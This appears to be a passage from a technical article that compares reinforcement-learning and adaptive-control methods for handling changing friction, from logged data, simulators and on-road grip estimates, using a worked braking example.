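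1. It sorts the target records into groups with similar next states, usually 30 or 50 groups for the walking robots.
2. It puts each source record into the nearest group and discards those that are far from all of them.
3. Within each group, a classifier estimates from the state and action whether a record came from the source or the target. From its answers, LoDADA calculates how much the two logs disagree about how to reach that kind of next state.
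4. It keeps 90% of the source records in the groups with the least disagreement, 80% in the middle groups and 70% in the rest.
5. It then trains with IQL, giving more weight to source records that resemble the target and penalising actions unlike those in the target log.

If a group of cars are all moving at 12.2 m/s after one second of full braking, those on dry roads were moving at 20 m/s a second earlier and those on slippery roads at about 15 m/s. The classifier can easily separate the two kinds of road from this difference, which would be absent if the cars had been cruising.

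The filter is mild and keeps most records from even the worst groups. Xia and colleagues found that stricter filtering did worse because it removed too many situations from the data. Their weighting is also mild. Among the source records that pass the filter, the least similar counts as much as a target record, and the rest count for more.

The tests use one million source transitions at normal friction and 5,000 at the target friction. This table gives the normalised score for pooling the logs with IQL, followed by the score for LoDADA:

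| Robot | 0.1 × friction | 0.5 × friction | 2 × friction | 5 × friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 55.1 → 53.8 | 58.9 → 55.5 | 17.5 → 62.3 | 7.8 → 28.6 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 26.1 → 28.1 | 24.8 → 33.6 | 10.2 → 10.4 | 7.9 → 8.0 |
| Half-cheetah (two legs) | 23.7 → 10.0 | 68.3 → 68.5 | 42.7 → 48.2 | 49.0 → 54.7 |
| Walker (two legs) | 5.7 → 20.2 | 67.9 → 81.4 | 72.9 → 62.0 | 5.4 → 15.9 |

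The ant's gains are very large at 2 and 5 times normal friction. DmC, a competing method that generates artificial target records, did nearly as well at 2 times, scoring 59.1. At 5 times, no competing method scored above 14.

The hopper gained almost nothing at those levels, nor did it with the other five methods Xia and colleagues tried. All of them scored between 10.1 and 10.6 at twice normal friction and between 6.9 and 8.1 at five times. According to Yan and colleagues, who use the same benchmark, the policies that produced its "medium" target data perform at about a third to a half of expert level. If so, every method did worse on the hopper than the policy that generated the 5,000 transitions it learned from.

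The left half of the table matters more for driving, because there the target is more slippery than the source. The eight scores in that half total 330 for pooling and 351 for LoDADA, a gain of 6%. In the right half, where the target has more grip, the totals are 213 and 290, a gain of 36%. So most of the benefit came when robots moved from a slippery surface to a less slippery one, which is the safer direction for a car. At a tenth of normal friction, the half-cheetah scored much lower with LoDADA than with pooling, although its pooled score varied widely between runs.

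Xia and colleagues also added different amounts of noise to different groups of source states and left the target unchanged. LoDADA's total was 29% higher than the next best method's. This is good evidence that comparing groups separately helps when the mismatch is local. However, the test resembles a faulty sensor more than a change of grip, because the noise changed the recorded states rather than the robot's movement.

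### What the small target log has to contain

All of these methods need data from the target. If a car made ten records a second, 5,000 transitions would take a little over eight minutes to collect. The data would have to include hard braking on the slippery surface, preferably on a closed track. Gentle driving gives the same next states on dry and slippery roads, so the classifiers would detect no difference and correct nothing. LoDADA's results stayed fairly stable when Xia and colleagues removed up to half of the target data, but got noticeably worse when they kept only 10% or 20%. Poor-quality target data also lowered its scores.

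They also need a single target condition. Each score in the table is for a policy trained for one level of friction. A road that is dry at noon and icy at dusk has two target conditions. Pooling the logs from both recreates the hidden mixture, and training a separate policy for each surface requires a way to tell which surface the car is on.

The target environment can also change after training. In *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a hopper policy on full source and target datasets and then restricted the robot's joints. The policy lost 41% of its performance under a medium restriction and 72% under a hard one. The losses were larger when they trained with only a tenth of the target data.

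Their remedy, DROCO, is cautious about outcomes instead of actions. It trains several models of the target's physics. For each source record, it takes one predicted next state from each model and values the action by the worst of them:

r + γ · min_i V(s′_i),

where V is the estimated value of a state and γ discounts later rewards. Target records keep their ordinary values. A further setting can make the penalty weaker or stronger than this, because the worst case is often too pessimistic.

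This kind of caution helps in the braking example. Suppose that seven models have all learned the log's crash rate of 0.6% for late braking, and that the value of the state the car ends in is the points for that outcome. The chance that at least one of the seven predicts a crash is about 4.2%, so the lowest of the seven predicted values averages 10 − 110 × 0.042 ≈ 5.4 points. This is below the 8 points for braking early, so the policy brakes early. The estimate is still far from the true value of −1, but it leads to the right decision. If slippery roads made up only 0.6% of approaches, the same caution would lose an average of 1.3 points per approach. If the log contained no late-braking crashes, no model would predict one.

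In one group of tests, DROCO's total score before any disturbance was 1,105.2, against 969.8 for the next best method. After a mild restriction of the half-cheetah's joints, its score fell by 19%, from 67.4 to 54.4. Another method, OTDF, started higher, at 79.6, but lost more than half its score. A change of body shape, which the source data had not included, lowered DROCO's score by 42% even at the mildest level. These tests did not vary friction. DROCO's formal guarantee covers only disturbances below a certain size, so it would not apply to an arbitrarily slippery road.

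### When the logging driver could see the ice

None of the methods so far removes confounding. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) builds a substitute model of the environment for a policy that cannot see the hidden factor. It uses proxies to correct the rewards, much as the evaluation method based on earlier and later observations does, and requires similar invertibility conditions. The hidden factor can stay fixed throughout a trip, as icy conditions often do.

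The transitions still come from averages in the log, which reflect what the driver knew about the ice. The correction therefore applies to the rewards but not to the car's movement, and the result depends on how the log records a crash. If the log subtracts 100 points in the same step as the decision to brake late, the corrected reward for late braking is −1, given good enough proxies. But if the car first moves to a "crashed" state and loses the points one step later, the risk of crashing is in the transitions. The model then keeps the log's crash rate of 0.6%, and late braking is worth 9.3 again.

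Grip mainly affects how a car moves, so this is a serious limitation for braking. The method would suit hidden passenger preferences better, because they change the reward but not the physics. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos assume a finite number of states and illustrate the method with a numerical example, which gives little evidence of how well it would work with continuous sensor readings.

Another option is to give confounded logs less influence over the final policy. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* uses them to guide a learner that then practises for itself. Reward shaping in its standard form adds

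γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to each reward, where Φ(s) is a guess at how good a state is. Over a whole trip these terms cancel, apart from the guess for the starting state, as long as Φ is zero at the end. They therefore change the total for every policy by the same amount.

If the estimate from the log is 9.3 points for the approach, shaping lowers the total for late braking from −1 to −10.3 and for early braking from 8 to −1.3, so early braking is still 9 points better. A bad estimate can slow learning, but it doesn't change which policy is best. The learner still has to practise, though, and practising late braking on ice requires a simulator or a test track.

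### Moving an estimate to another town

Liao and colleagues' method is for logs that are confounded and were also gathered in a different setting from the one where the policy will be used. It relies on *transport*, which means using data from one setting to work out what would happen in another.

The cold-road alarm from the section on imitation gives a simpler example. It goes off on 80% of slippery approaches and 5% of dry ones. We would expect it to have gone off in four of the five late crashes in our log and about 40 of the 810 successful late stops. Working backwards as before, we find that all five crashes happened on slippery roads and all 810 stops on dry ones. So late braking always fails on a slippery road and always works on a dry one.

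Next, the new town. Its log needs no braking records at all, only how often the alarm goes off. If the rate is 35%, the share of slippery approaches is

(0.35 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 40%.

That gives late braking its correct value of −34. DARA could not get this figure from the two drivers' logs.

The calculation works only under three conditions. First, the alarm must be equally reliable in both towns, and someone must know how reliable it is or have a second proxy to check it against. Second, the old log must include some late braking on slippery roads to show what happens there. Third, the calculation needs far more than 1,000 approaches, because with fewer the estimated number of late stops on slippery roads is too uncertain to show that late braking on ice always fails. An engineer can instead use physics to work out what happens when a car brakes late on ice, and use the alarm only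 to estimate the new mix of roads.

### When old logs help a car that is still learning

If the car keeps learning while in use, it can gradually replace a bad estimate with one based on its own experience. Whether the old log helps depends on how biased it is for the action in question.

Suppose the old log is very large and its estimate of an action's value is wrong by b. The car has tried the action m times itself, with a standard deviation of σ in the outcomes. Its own average has a squared error of σ²/m on average. If it pools its few results with a huge log, the squared error is close to b². The old log therefore improves the estimate only while

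m < σ²/b².

For late braking on the roads where our log came from, b is about 10.3 and σ is 33, so the log stops helping after about ten tries. In the colder town, where b is 43 and σ is 54, the log stops helping after the first try. For early braking, b is zero, so the log never does harm.

Pooling also makes the mistake slow to correct. If the car adds its own late stops to the 815 in the log, and one in ten of these new stops ends in a crash, the pooled average doesn't fall to 8 until the car has braked late 120 times and crashed 12 times. With a log of a million approaches, it would take 12,000 crashes. A car that started with no log of late braking would stop favoring it after the first crash, provided the crash came within its first 54 late stops, which is almost certain.

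Discarding the old data can do harm, as Lee and colleagues found with their running robot, but so can the corrections described above. Yan and colleagues tested several methods that let the learner practise in both the source and the target, under changes to gravity and joints. DARC, the online method on which DARA is based, scored 488.0 in total, compared with 812.8 for SAC, an ordinary online method, and 912.6 for STC.

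For braking, we can sort the old records by deceleration, without a classifier. A road with μ = 0.3 allows braking at up to 2.9 m/s², and an early stop needs 2.5. Any record that stays below 2.9 m/s² would have turned out the same on that road, regardless of who was driving or what they could see, so it is safe to keep. Records of harder stops should be used only if the road is known to have been equally slippery.

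## Training in simulators with varied friction

A simulator can produce thousands of hard stops on ice without damaging a car. It also removes the confounding, because the policy learns from its own driving, so its crash rate when braking late is the true one for the simulated roads. But the designer invented those roads and the way tyres behave on them, so the rate may be different on real roads.

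*Domain randomisation* means training in a simulator that draws its physical parameters at random for each run. To randomise friction, a designer must choose the range of μ, whether the policy receives μ as an input, and whether the policy has any memory of the drive so far.

### The range of μ

From 20 m/s, a car can stop within 35 m if μ is at least 0.58. Suppose the simulator draws μ evenly between some lower limit and 1.0, and the policy has no information about its value. With a lower limit of 0.6, late braking always works, so the policy learns to brake late. With a lower limit of 0.55, about 7% of late stops end in a crash. Late braking then averages 2.1 points and early braking earns 8, so the policy learns to brake early. On the roads of the worked example, where 10% of approaches are slippery, that small change in the range raises the policy's average score from −1 to 8 points.

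Very wide friction ranges can also hurt performance. Below a μ of about 0.25, even a car that brakes at 80 m hits the obstacle. If the range goes down to 0.05, a policy without information about μ must approach at 32 km/h to guarantee stopping within 80 m, on dry roads as well as icy ones. In *RMA*, a paper on walking robots, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) object that domain randomisation gives up performance for robustness and produces an overcautious policy.

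### What it costs not to know μ

Even when the simulator uses a sensible range of friction values, a policy that can't tell slippery roads from dry ones has to brake early on both. A policy that receives the friction coefficient μ can brake late on dry roads.

| Policy | 10% slippery | 40% slippery |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on dry roads, always brakes late | −1 | −34 |
| Trained on both surfaces, not told μ, no memory | 8 | 8 |
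| Trained on both surfaces and told μ | 9.8 | 9.2 |

The loss from not knowing μ is therefore 1.8 points per approach at the first location and 1.2 at the second. It peaks at just under 2 points at the break-even ice share of 1.8%, then falls as ice becomes more common, because early braking is the right choice more often.

Giving the policy μ also makes it less important for the designer to guess correctly how often roads will be slippery. A policy that receives μ learns the best action for each surface separately, so the mix of surfaces in training affects only how much practice it gets on each. Without μ, the action a policy learns depends on the mix, so a simulator with 1% slippery roads would teach it to brake late.

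Memory doesn't help at the first stop of a trip, but it can help later if the surface stays the same. Suppose 10% of trips are slippery throughout, each trip has n stops, and a crash ends the trip. Always braking early earns 8n points. A policy with memory could brake late at the first stop and, if it doesn't crash, brake late for the rest of the trip, since the road must be dry. That earns 9n − 10 points on average, which is more than 8n if the trip has more than ten stops.

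So a policy with memory and this reward would learn to test the road by risking a crash, and it would crash on one trip in ten. To prevent this on a trip of 50 stops, the designer would have to raise the crash penalty from 100 to more than 500 points. (A brief, firm press of the brake well before the obstacle would be a cheaper test, if the policy can choose one.)

### Two studies of simulated traffic

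The *SceneFactory* test compared a weather-aware policy with one trained only on dry asphalt. The weather-aware policy received the water depth and pavement type as inputs, and 10% of its training worlds had wet roads. Both policies then drove 624 vehicles through 64 road layouts that neither had seen. Their success rates were nearly equal, but on the moderately wet road the peak braking needed to avoid a crash was 27.8 m/s² for the weather-aware policy, compared with 58.7 m/s² for the dry-trained one.

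This measure is v²/2d, where v is the speed at which a car is closing on another and d is the gap between them. A car closing at 10 m/s across a gap of 85 cm would need to decelerate at about 59 m/s². The value grows without limit as the gap approaches zero, and *SceneFactory* let cars keep driving after collisions, so a few contacts or near-contacts could account for much of the average. About 6% of vehicles collided under each policy.

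The researchers' table shows a gap between the policies even on dry road, with 37.1 for the weather-aware policy and 50.2 for the other, though the researchers describe the gap there as absent. It is smaller than the gap on wet road, but it suggests that some of the wet-road difference may have nothing to do with rain.

They suggest that the success rates were equal because making only 10% of the worlds wet gave the policy too little practice. Another possible reason is that there was little to gain from knowing the surface. The wet road had a μ of 0.86, which lets a car stop from 20 m/s in about 24 m, so even late braking would work. The only other wet condition was hard rain with a μ of about 0.001, where both policies reached their goals about 8% of the time. With that little grip, a car can gain only half a metre per second in a 50-second episode. The test included no friction values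 between these extremes, such as that of snow, where knowing the surface would matter most.

Sisask and colleagues instead hid from the policy both the friction and the steering and acceleration gains, which changed the strength of each car's responses by up to 10%. Varying the gains helped the policies cope with CARLA, probably because a policy can correct for a wrong gain. If the car turns too little, the policy observes the error a tenth of a second later and steers more. It cannot correct in this way for braking too late on ice.

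The friction range starts at a μ of 0.7, which excludes snow and ice. The most slippery road in the range has enough grip for braking at almost 6.9 m/s², which would stop a car from 20 m/s in about 29 m. The policy's hardest braking command is only 4 m/s², or 4.4 m/s² with the highest gain, so braking in a straight line never reaches the friction limit. Hidden friction therefore affects the cars mainly in curves, and the policy cannot learn from this simulator how stopping distances change with the surface.

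The driving results were modest, though for reasons that seem unrelated to grip. On CARLA's standard test routes, both versions of the policy had a driving score of about 30, compared with 93 for Gigaflow, an earlier system that also learned by driving among copies of itself. Sisask and colleagues attribute much of the gap to red lights and stop signs. Gigaflow's policy received its steering and acceleration gains as inputs, but the systems differed in too many other ways for the scores to show how much this helped.

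The version without memory, which used only current observations, completed 84% of its routes on average after training on 57 years of simulated driving. The version with memory completed 56%, despite training on 630 years. The two versions also had different network designs, so this isn't good evidence against memory.

### Lane-keeping in snow

A designer can also prepare a policy for slippery roads without varying μ at all, by disturbing its actions. Aghdasian, Abdollahi and Iglie (2025), in *Tackling Snow-Induced Challenges*, trained lane-keeping policies against an *adversary*, a second policy that learns to make the first one fail. The car executes a blend of the two commands:

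executed action = (1 − α) × policy's action + α × adversary's action,

with α = 0.1. The driving policy learns to earn as much reward as possible against the worst disturbance that the adversary can produce.

The researchers trained the policies in CARLA at a fixed friction coefficient (μ) of 0.6, with artificial snowflakes in the camera image and some lane markings removed. They then tested them on 50 random routes with μ lowered to 0.5. The root-mean-square distance error was 0.42 m for DDPG, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and 0.34 m for the same method with an adversary. Adding a recurrent network, which gives the policy a memory, reduced the error to 0.27 m. A version without the recurrent network had the lowest error, 0.23 m. It worked directly from the camera image and used an attention mechanism to pick out the relevant parts.

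The first three methods used the same system to find the lane, so the adversary and the memory probably both helped. But the test combined poor visibility with low grip, and the results don't separate their effects. The change in grip was also small. In the 50-metre-radius curve described earlier, friction limits speed to 62 km/h at a μ of 0.6 and 56 km/h at 0.5, compared with 36 km/h on snow.

A 10% adversary is a weak substitute for ice. Suppose the pedal command runs from −1 for full braking to +1 for full acceleration. When the policy brakes fully, the adversary can reduce the braking only to 80%. On a dry road the car would then stop in about 32 m, so late braking would still always work. The slippery road in our example removes more than 60% of the braking force.

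Aghdasian and colleagues also tested two of the controllers on a small robotic car, on a track of tatami mats with lane markings, artificial snow and patches of oil. The camera-based version followed the track more steadily and recovered better from disturbances, but they give no figures for this test. They had first fine-tuned both controllers on real driving with the car, so the test doesn't show how well a policy trained only in the simulator would have performed.

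### Teachers and students

Telling the policy μ is easy in a simulator, but a real robot has no sensor for it. *Teacher-student training* tries to keep most of the benefit anyway. A teacher learns with access to μ, and a student then learns to manage without it by using recent motion. Kumar and colleagues developed an influential version for a four-legged robot, which they called Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA):

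1. In simulation, a base policy learns to walk by trial and error. Besides the robot's state and its previous action, it receives eight numbers that summarise its surroundings. A second network computes this summary from the true friction, payload, motor strength and other hidden factors.
2. An adaptation module then learns to predict the eight numbers from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. The simulator knows the right answers, so this is ordinary supervised learning.
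3. On the real robot, the module's prediction takes the place of the true summary. The module updates it about ten times a second, while the base policy acts a hundred times a second.

The method relies on the same command producing different movements on different ground. The module doesn't have to recover μ itself. If two hidden factors have the same effect on the robot, the module doesn't need to tell them apart, because the base policy would respond to both in the same way.

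In the second step, the robot walks using the module's own predictions, which are poor at first, while the simulator supplies the correct summary for each moment. Kumar and colleagues do this so that the module learns from stumbles as well as smooth walking. This method should also keep the module from treating past actions as evidence about the ground, the mistake described in the section on imitation.

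"RMA: Rapid Motor Adaptation for Legged Robots" trained a policy in simulation with friction coefficients between 0.05 and 4.5, then ran it on a real robot without further training. The robot walked on sand, mud, tall grass and hiking trails without failing in any trial. It succeeded in 70% of trials walking down steps on a trail and in 80% walking over piles of cement and pebbles.

A walking robot pushes against the ground with every step, so poor grip soon shows in its movement. Driving is harder in this respect, because a cruising car gives almost no such sign in the half-second before it brakes.

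A student that cannot tell the surfaces apart can do worse than a policy that never had a teacher. Suppose the summary is μ, and the teacher has trained on the whole range from 0.3 to 0.8. A student that minimises its squared error will predict the average μ when it has no other information, so the teacher's policy acts as if every road had that friction, although no road in the example does. Where 10% of approaches are slippery, the average is 0.75. A car with that much grip stops in 27 m, so the policy brakes late and earns −1. Where 40% are slippery, the average is 0.6 and the stopping distance is 34 m, so the policy again brakes late and earns −34.

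*Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) addresses this weakness by adding a stage in which the base policy trains further with the imperfect estimate. It notes that the estimate can be noisy because recent motion may not fully reveal the hidden factors. In our example, the policy would sometimes crash when given an estimate of 0.75, so it would learn to brake early. It would then earn 8 points, the same as domain randomisation without a teacher, because the student's estimate adds no information.

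### Robots on wet vinyl and cooking oil

Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, trained two policies for a four-legged robot, one with friction fixed at 1.0 and one with friction drawn between 0.6 and 1.0. Neither policy received the friction value. On real wet vinyl, the fixed-friction policy fell in 3 of 10 trials while walking forward, and the varied-friction policy never fell. Both slipped when walking backward, and they differed little on carpet.

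The result is encouraging, but it depends on three falls. If the two policies were equally reliable, all three falls would still occur under the same policy about one time in five.

The same team trained another policy on increasingly steep simulated slopes. When the robot crossed the side of a slope, it sometimes stopped halfway and stood still. Naik and colleagues think the policy may have learned this to avoid the penalty for falling. The equivalent for a car would be stopping on a wet motorway, where it could be hit from behind. A simulator with no traffic behind the car would not penalise that danger.

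Other work suggests that a robot's joints give limited information about grip. In *SlipSense*, Liu, Cheah and Chuah (2026) put force sensors in a robot's feet and used a recurrent network to detect slips. The network detected slips of about 24 mm on average, with 86% accuracy. Its detection was about 3.3 times finer than that of a method that worked out foot speed from the robot's motion, and its accuracy was 24% higher in relative terms. The system can detect a slip only after the foot starts slipping, and it does not yet change how the robot walks.

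A camera can give earlier warning. In *Spectral Signature Mapping from RGB Imagery for Terrain-Aware Navigation* (2025), a four-legged robot had to cross a whiteboard covered in cooking oil. It slipped and failed when its controller used a fixed friction value, but stayed stable when the controller used friction estimated from camera images. This controller calculated its movements from a physical model rather than learning them by trial and error, so the test supports giving a robot μ but doesn't measure how well a student can infer it.

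In *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025), a learned policy passes its commands to a second controller that enforces physical limits on the whole body. The researchers tested this combination outdoors on an ice rink and in deep snow. It could also suit cars, where a conventional controller could keep braking and steering within the available grip, provided it had a reasonable estimate of μ.

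None of these recent tests compares teacher-student training with ordinary domain randomisation on the same slippery surface. That comparison would show how much of the teacher's information the student recovers.

### What simulated tyres get wrong

All these methods learn from the simulator's tyre model, and some of these models are very simple. Sisask and colleagues cap a car's acceleration at μg, which correctly makes braking and cornering share the grip. But the force from a real tyre also depends on how much it slips. In *Race to Recovery*, Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (2026) describe a sideways force that at first rises in proportion to the tyre's slip angle, peaks near the friction limit, and then falls as the tyre begins to slide. Braking force depends on slip in a similar way.

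In the braking example, the drop in grip after the peak can cause a crash. On the slippery road, an early stop needs a μ of at least 0.255, which is 85% of the 0.3 available. If the wheels lock and sliding reduces the tyres' grip by more than 15%, the car hits the obstacle. A simulator that only caps the acceleration would never produce this crash, and a policy trained in it would treat early braking as completely safe. Anti-lock brakes are designed to prevent this loss of grip, so the simulator needs to model them too.

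*SceneFactory* has a more detailed friction model, but it simplifies how friction acts on the car:

- It calculates μ for a water depth at one reference speed, 50 km/h. Deep water lifts a fast tyre off the road more than a slow one, so a real driver can regain grip by slowing down. A policy in this simulator can't learn that.
- All the wheels in a simulated world have the same friction, so there are no icy bridges or wet patches.
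- An artificial force that opposes sideways motion stands in for part of the tyre's behaviour. Its formula contains no μ, so it appears to help the car as much on a slippery road as on a dry one.
- Asphalt keeps most of its grip under half a millimetre of water and has practically none under a full millimetre. Values typical of snow occur only in a narrow band between the two.

The researchers state that nobody has checked the friction model against measured braking or cornering forces. Two of their appendices also give conflicting descriptions of how it works. In one, weather changes only what the policy observes, not the road surface, while in the other, each vehicle's tyres get their own friction. If the first is how training worked, the weather-aware policy learned with a rain signal that had no effect on grip. Friction must have changed at least in the hard-rain test, because almost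 no car reached its goal.

*SceneFactory* also trained a policy in a simplified simulator with no tyres, sideways slip, suspension or contact forces. This policy reached its goal every time in that simulator, but only 47.3% of the time in the full one. A policy trained in the full simulator reached its goal there 80.1% of the time. Some of the gap may be due to the missing suspension rather than the missing tyres.

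An engineer can reduce such errors by fitting the simulator to a real vehicle. *QuadVerse* (2026) does this for the ground under a walking robot. A language model roughly estimates the friction of each type of terrain. The method then replays real walks in the simulator to adjust the estimates for areas where the robot tends to slip. Doing the same for a car would require recordings of its tyres slipping, which ordinary driving logs seldom contain.

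Ilie and colleagues replayed recorded commands in the simulator and fitted 29 properties of a one-tenth-scale car, 21 of them describing its tyres, to reduce the difference between the simulated and real motion. They also modelled the delay between a command and the car's response. Their policy first learned to race, which taught it to control a sliding car, and then learned to recover from skids. In simulation, it recovered from 109 of 294 starting states, while a simple path-following controller that could steer but not change its speed recovered from 38. On the real car, the policy recovered half the time from a difficult state in which the simple controller always failed.

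Ilie and colleagues recommend randomising as little as possible, to avoid making the policy worse than necessary. They varied only the four most influential tyre properties and a few steering and motor limits and delays, usually by about 5% and never by more than 15%. This covers the small changes they expect from tyre wear and battery level, but it would not cover a change in the weather. Varying a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.8 by 15% gives values from 0.68 to 0.92, and a car can brake late and stop in time at all of them. A designer who wants the policy to handle snow has to include it as a separate surface, with its own tyre measurements and small variations.

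## Estimating grip and adapting while driving

A policy that can use μ must estimate it on a real road, where no simulator supplies the value. As in the logs, gentle braking gives only a lower bound on grip, so the car has to brake harder to get a better estimate.

Suppose the car brakes briefly while the obstacle is still far away. If it aims for a deceleration of 2 m/s², it slows at the same rate on a dry road (μ = 0.8) and a slippery one (μ = 0.3). If it aims for 4 m/s², it reaches 4 m/s² on the dry road but at most about 2.9 m/s² on the slippery one.

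Even the harder tap gives the same result at μ = 0.5 as at μ = 0.8, but late braking requires 5.7 m/s², which is possible only at μ = 0.8. This doesn't matter in the worked example, which has only two kinds of road. On real roads, a car would have to brake almost as hard during the test as it would later.

Wheel slip gives a weaker hint at lower forces. Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction*, use a tyre formula that shows why it is weak. When the car is not cornering, it reduces to

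F = Cκ − C²κ|κ|/(3μF_z) + C³κ³/(27(μF_z)²),

where F is the force along the car, κ the slip, C the tyre's stiffness and F_z the load on it. At small slips the first term dominates, and it does not contain μ. By this formula, braking at 1 m/s² takes about 9% more slip at μ = 0.3 than at μ = 0.8, and braking at 2 m/s² takes about 27% more. If the stiffness is 20 times the load, the second difference is between 1.1% and 1.4% slip. A car that doesn't know its tyres' stiffness to within a quarter could easily mistake one surface for the other.

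### From a brake tap to a belief

A reading from the brake tap changes the car's belief about the surface by Bayes' rule:

odds of slippery after = odds before × P(reading | slippery) / P(reading | dry).

In the colder town, where 40% of approaches are slippery, the odds of a slippery road start at 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Suppose the error in measured deceleration is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². After a 4 m/s² brake tap, a reading of 3.2 m/s² is about 3.2 times as likely on the slippery road as on the dry one. This raises the odds to about 2.1, a probability of about 68%.

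A reading of 4.1 lowers the probability to about 4.5%, which is still above the break-even point of 1.8%, so the car should brake early. A second reading of 4.1 lowers it to about 0.3%, and late braking is then worth 9.6 points.

The second reading counts as fully new evidence only if its error is independent of the first reading's error. A 5% downhill slope lowers the deceleration by about 0.5 m/s² on every brake tap, and badly calibrated brakes would also shift every reading in the same direction. If both readings have exactly the same error, the second adds no information and the probability stays at 4.5%.

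The table shows the average score of a car that taps, updates its belief and then chooses the better action, if errors are independent and the taps themselves don't lower the score.

| Evidence before the decision | 10% slippery | 40% slippery |
|---|---|---|
| No tap | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| One tap | 8.7 | 8.2 |
| Two taps | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| Four taps | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| Grip known exactly | 9.8 | 9.2 |

Where ice is common, one tap gains little because only a reading above about 4.3 justifies late braking, and a dry road produces one that high about a quarter of the time. Four taps recover most of the benefit of knowing μ, but few passengers would accept four firm taps before every junction.

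Tapping the brakes also slows the car. Half a second of braking at 2.9 m/s² on the slippery road reduces its speed from 20 to about 18.5 m/s and its stopping distance from 68 to 58 m.

### Controllers that estimate grip as they drive

*Adaptive control* learns from whatever forces the car uses in normal driving, so it needs no special tests. The controller contains a physical model of the car and adjusts uncertain numbers in it, such as those that depend on μ, as the car drives.

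The controller in Zhou, Chang and colleagues' paper has two layers. The upper layer plans 50 times a second, looking about five seconds ahead for the fastest motion that the current grip estimate allows. The lower layer adjusts the driving force 200 times a second to follow the planned speed. It also compares the car's measured acceleration with what the tyre formula predicts from the wheel slip, and uses the difference to correct the grip estimate.

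The formula applies only while the tyre has grip to spare. Once a tyre slides, extra slip brings no extra force, and an estimator that keeps fitting the formula will get the wrong answer. The controller therefore has an *estimation monitor*, which measures how steeply force has risen with slip in recent data. If the slope is too shallow, the monitor stops the learning and resets the estimate a little at a time:

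θ̂ ← γ_r θ̂ + (1 − γ_r) θ_max.

Here θ̂ stands for the estimated parameters, which get larger as grip falls, and θ_max for their values at the lowest grip the designers allow. The factor γ_r is between 0 and 1, and a smaller value makes the reset faster. A sudden reset could leave the planner with no solution, because the car might already be going faster than the new limits permit.

The researchers tested the controller on a simulated 2.4 km circuit. The friction coefficient μ was 1.0 for the first 23 m, then dropped to 0.3, and later sections had values of 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.4. The controller started with an estimate of 1.0 and finished the lap in 153 seconds. Planners with μ fixed at 1.0 and 0.6 crashed in the section where μ was 0.3, after 200 and 262 m respectively. A planner with μ fixed at 0.3 stayed on the road but took 203 seconds.

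The adaptive controller was therefore as safe as the cautious one on this lap and much faster. But fast laps reveal far more about grip than commuting does, and the test had no obstacles.

The paper shows mathematically that such a controller keeps the speed within 0.05 m/s of the plan even if the grip estimate is wrong, but only if the tyres can deliver the force it commands. They can't do that when a car on ice needs to stop within 35 m.

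The grip estimate converges to the true value only under further conditions, including *persistent excitation*, which requires the signals the estimator learns from to stay strong enough throughout the drive. In this controller, these signals grow with the square and the cube of the slip, so halving the slip cuts one to a quarter and the other to an eighth. A cruising car's tires slip so little that the estimator has almost nothing to learn from. The proof also assumes constant grip, so it does not cover the surface changes in the test.

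The designers limit μ to between 0.2 and 1.05. This range covers snow but not the slipperiest ice, so even after a complete reset, a car on such ice would plan for more grip than it had.

A learned policy can also adjust μ in a controller's model. Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, trained one for drifting, in which the car's rear tyres are deliberately made to slide. Ten times a second, the policy chooses a value of μ and the curvature of the path to follow. A conventional controller then uses both to calculate the steering and the driving force.

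The policy chooses μ from the car's position and heading errors, its steering angle and the shape of the path, without observing wheel slip or acceleration. It learns whatever value makes the car follow the path well. That value can also compensate for other errors in the tyre model, so it is not really a measurement of the road. Letting the policy choose μ reduced the typical error in the car's speed from 0.52 to 0.46 m/s but made path-following slightly worse.

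A *predictive safety filter* sits between the policy and the controller. It predicts the car's path over the next ten steps and changes the chosen curvature as little as possible to keep the car within 1.5 m of its intended line. Adding the filter reduced the average sideways error by 26%.

The filter checks only the curvature, so a value of μ that is too high passes through to the controller. The filter's own prediction also leaves out μ and assumes that the car's speed and rate of turn stay constant, so the filter can approve a path that the tyres cannot follow. The trained policy did better than a conventional planner on three new tracks, but these tests were all in simulation and none of them covered a different surface.

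### Looking at the road ahead

The tyres provide evidence only about the road under the car, but a camera can detect snow before the car reaches it, which leaves time to slow down.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-CASE*, use a vision-language model, which takes an image and a written instruction and returns text. Every two seconds it classifies the view from the front camera by road surface (dry, wet or snow), weather, time of day and lighting. A table converts the surface into a μ of 0.8, 0.4 or 0.2, and the other labels into a score for visibility. These two numbers set limits on what the car's controller may do, including a minimum distance to the vehicle ahead:

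d = vρ + ½āρ² + (v + āρ)²/(2b) − v_L²/(2b_L) + Δ.

The car is travelling at v and the vehicle ahead at v_L. In the worst case, the car accelerates at ā for a response time ρ before it brakes at b, while the vehicle ahead brakes at b_L. The braking rate b is the smaller of μg and the brakes' limit. On a slippery road b is smaller, so the minimum distance grows. The term Δ adds a margin for poor visibility. The controller also checks the curvature of the road ahead, so it slows before a snowy bend.

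The researchers tested this in the CARLA simulator. On snow, with no other vehicle to follow, two controllers that had no information about the surface each completed 6 of 18 runs, while the informed controller completed all 18. The uninformed controllers succeeded only at the lowest speed on each of two maps (40 and 70 km/h) and left the lane at every higher speed. The 18 runs were six situations repeated three times, so the comparison is effectively between two situations completed and six. The result still makes physical sense, because the cars that didn't slow down entered the bends too fast for the snow.

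The failing controllers' average distance from the centre of the lane was about 0.05 m, compared with 0.20 m for the informed controller, but the two averages cover different stretches of driving. A run ended as soon as the car left its lane, so the failing controllers' average includes only the easy driving before each failure. The informed controller's average includes the whole route, with the bends where the others had failed.

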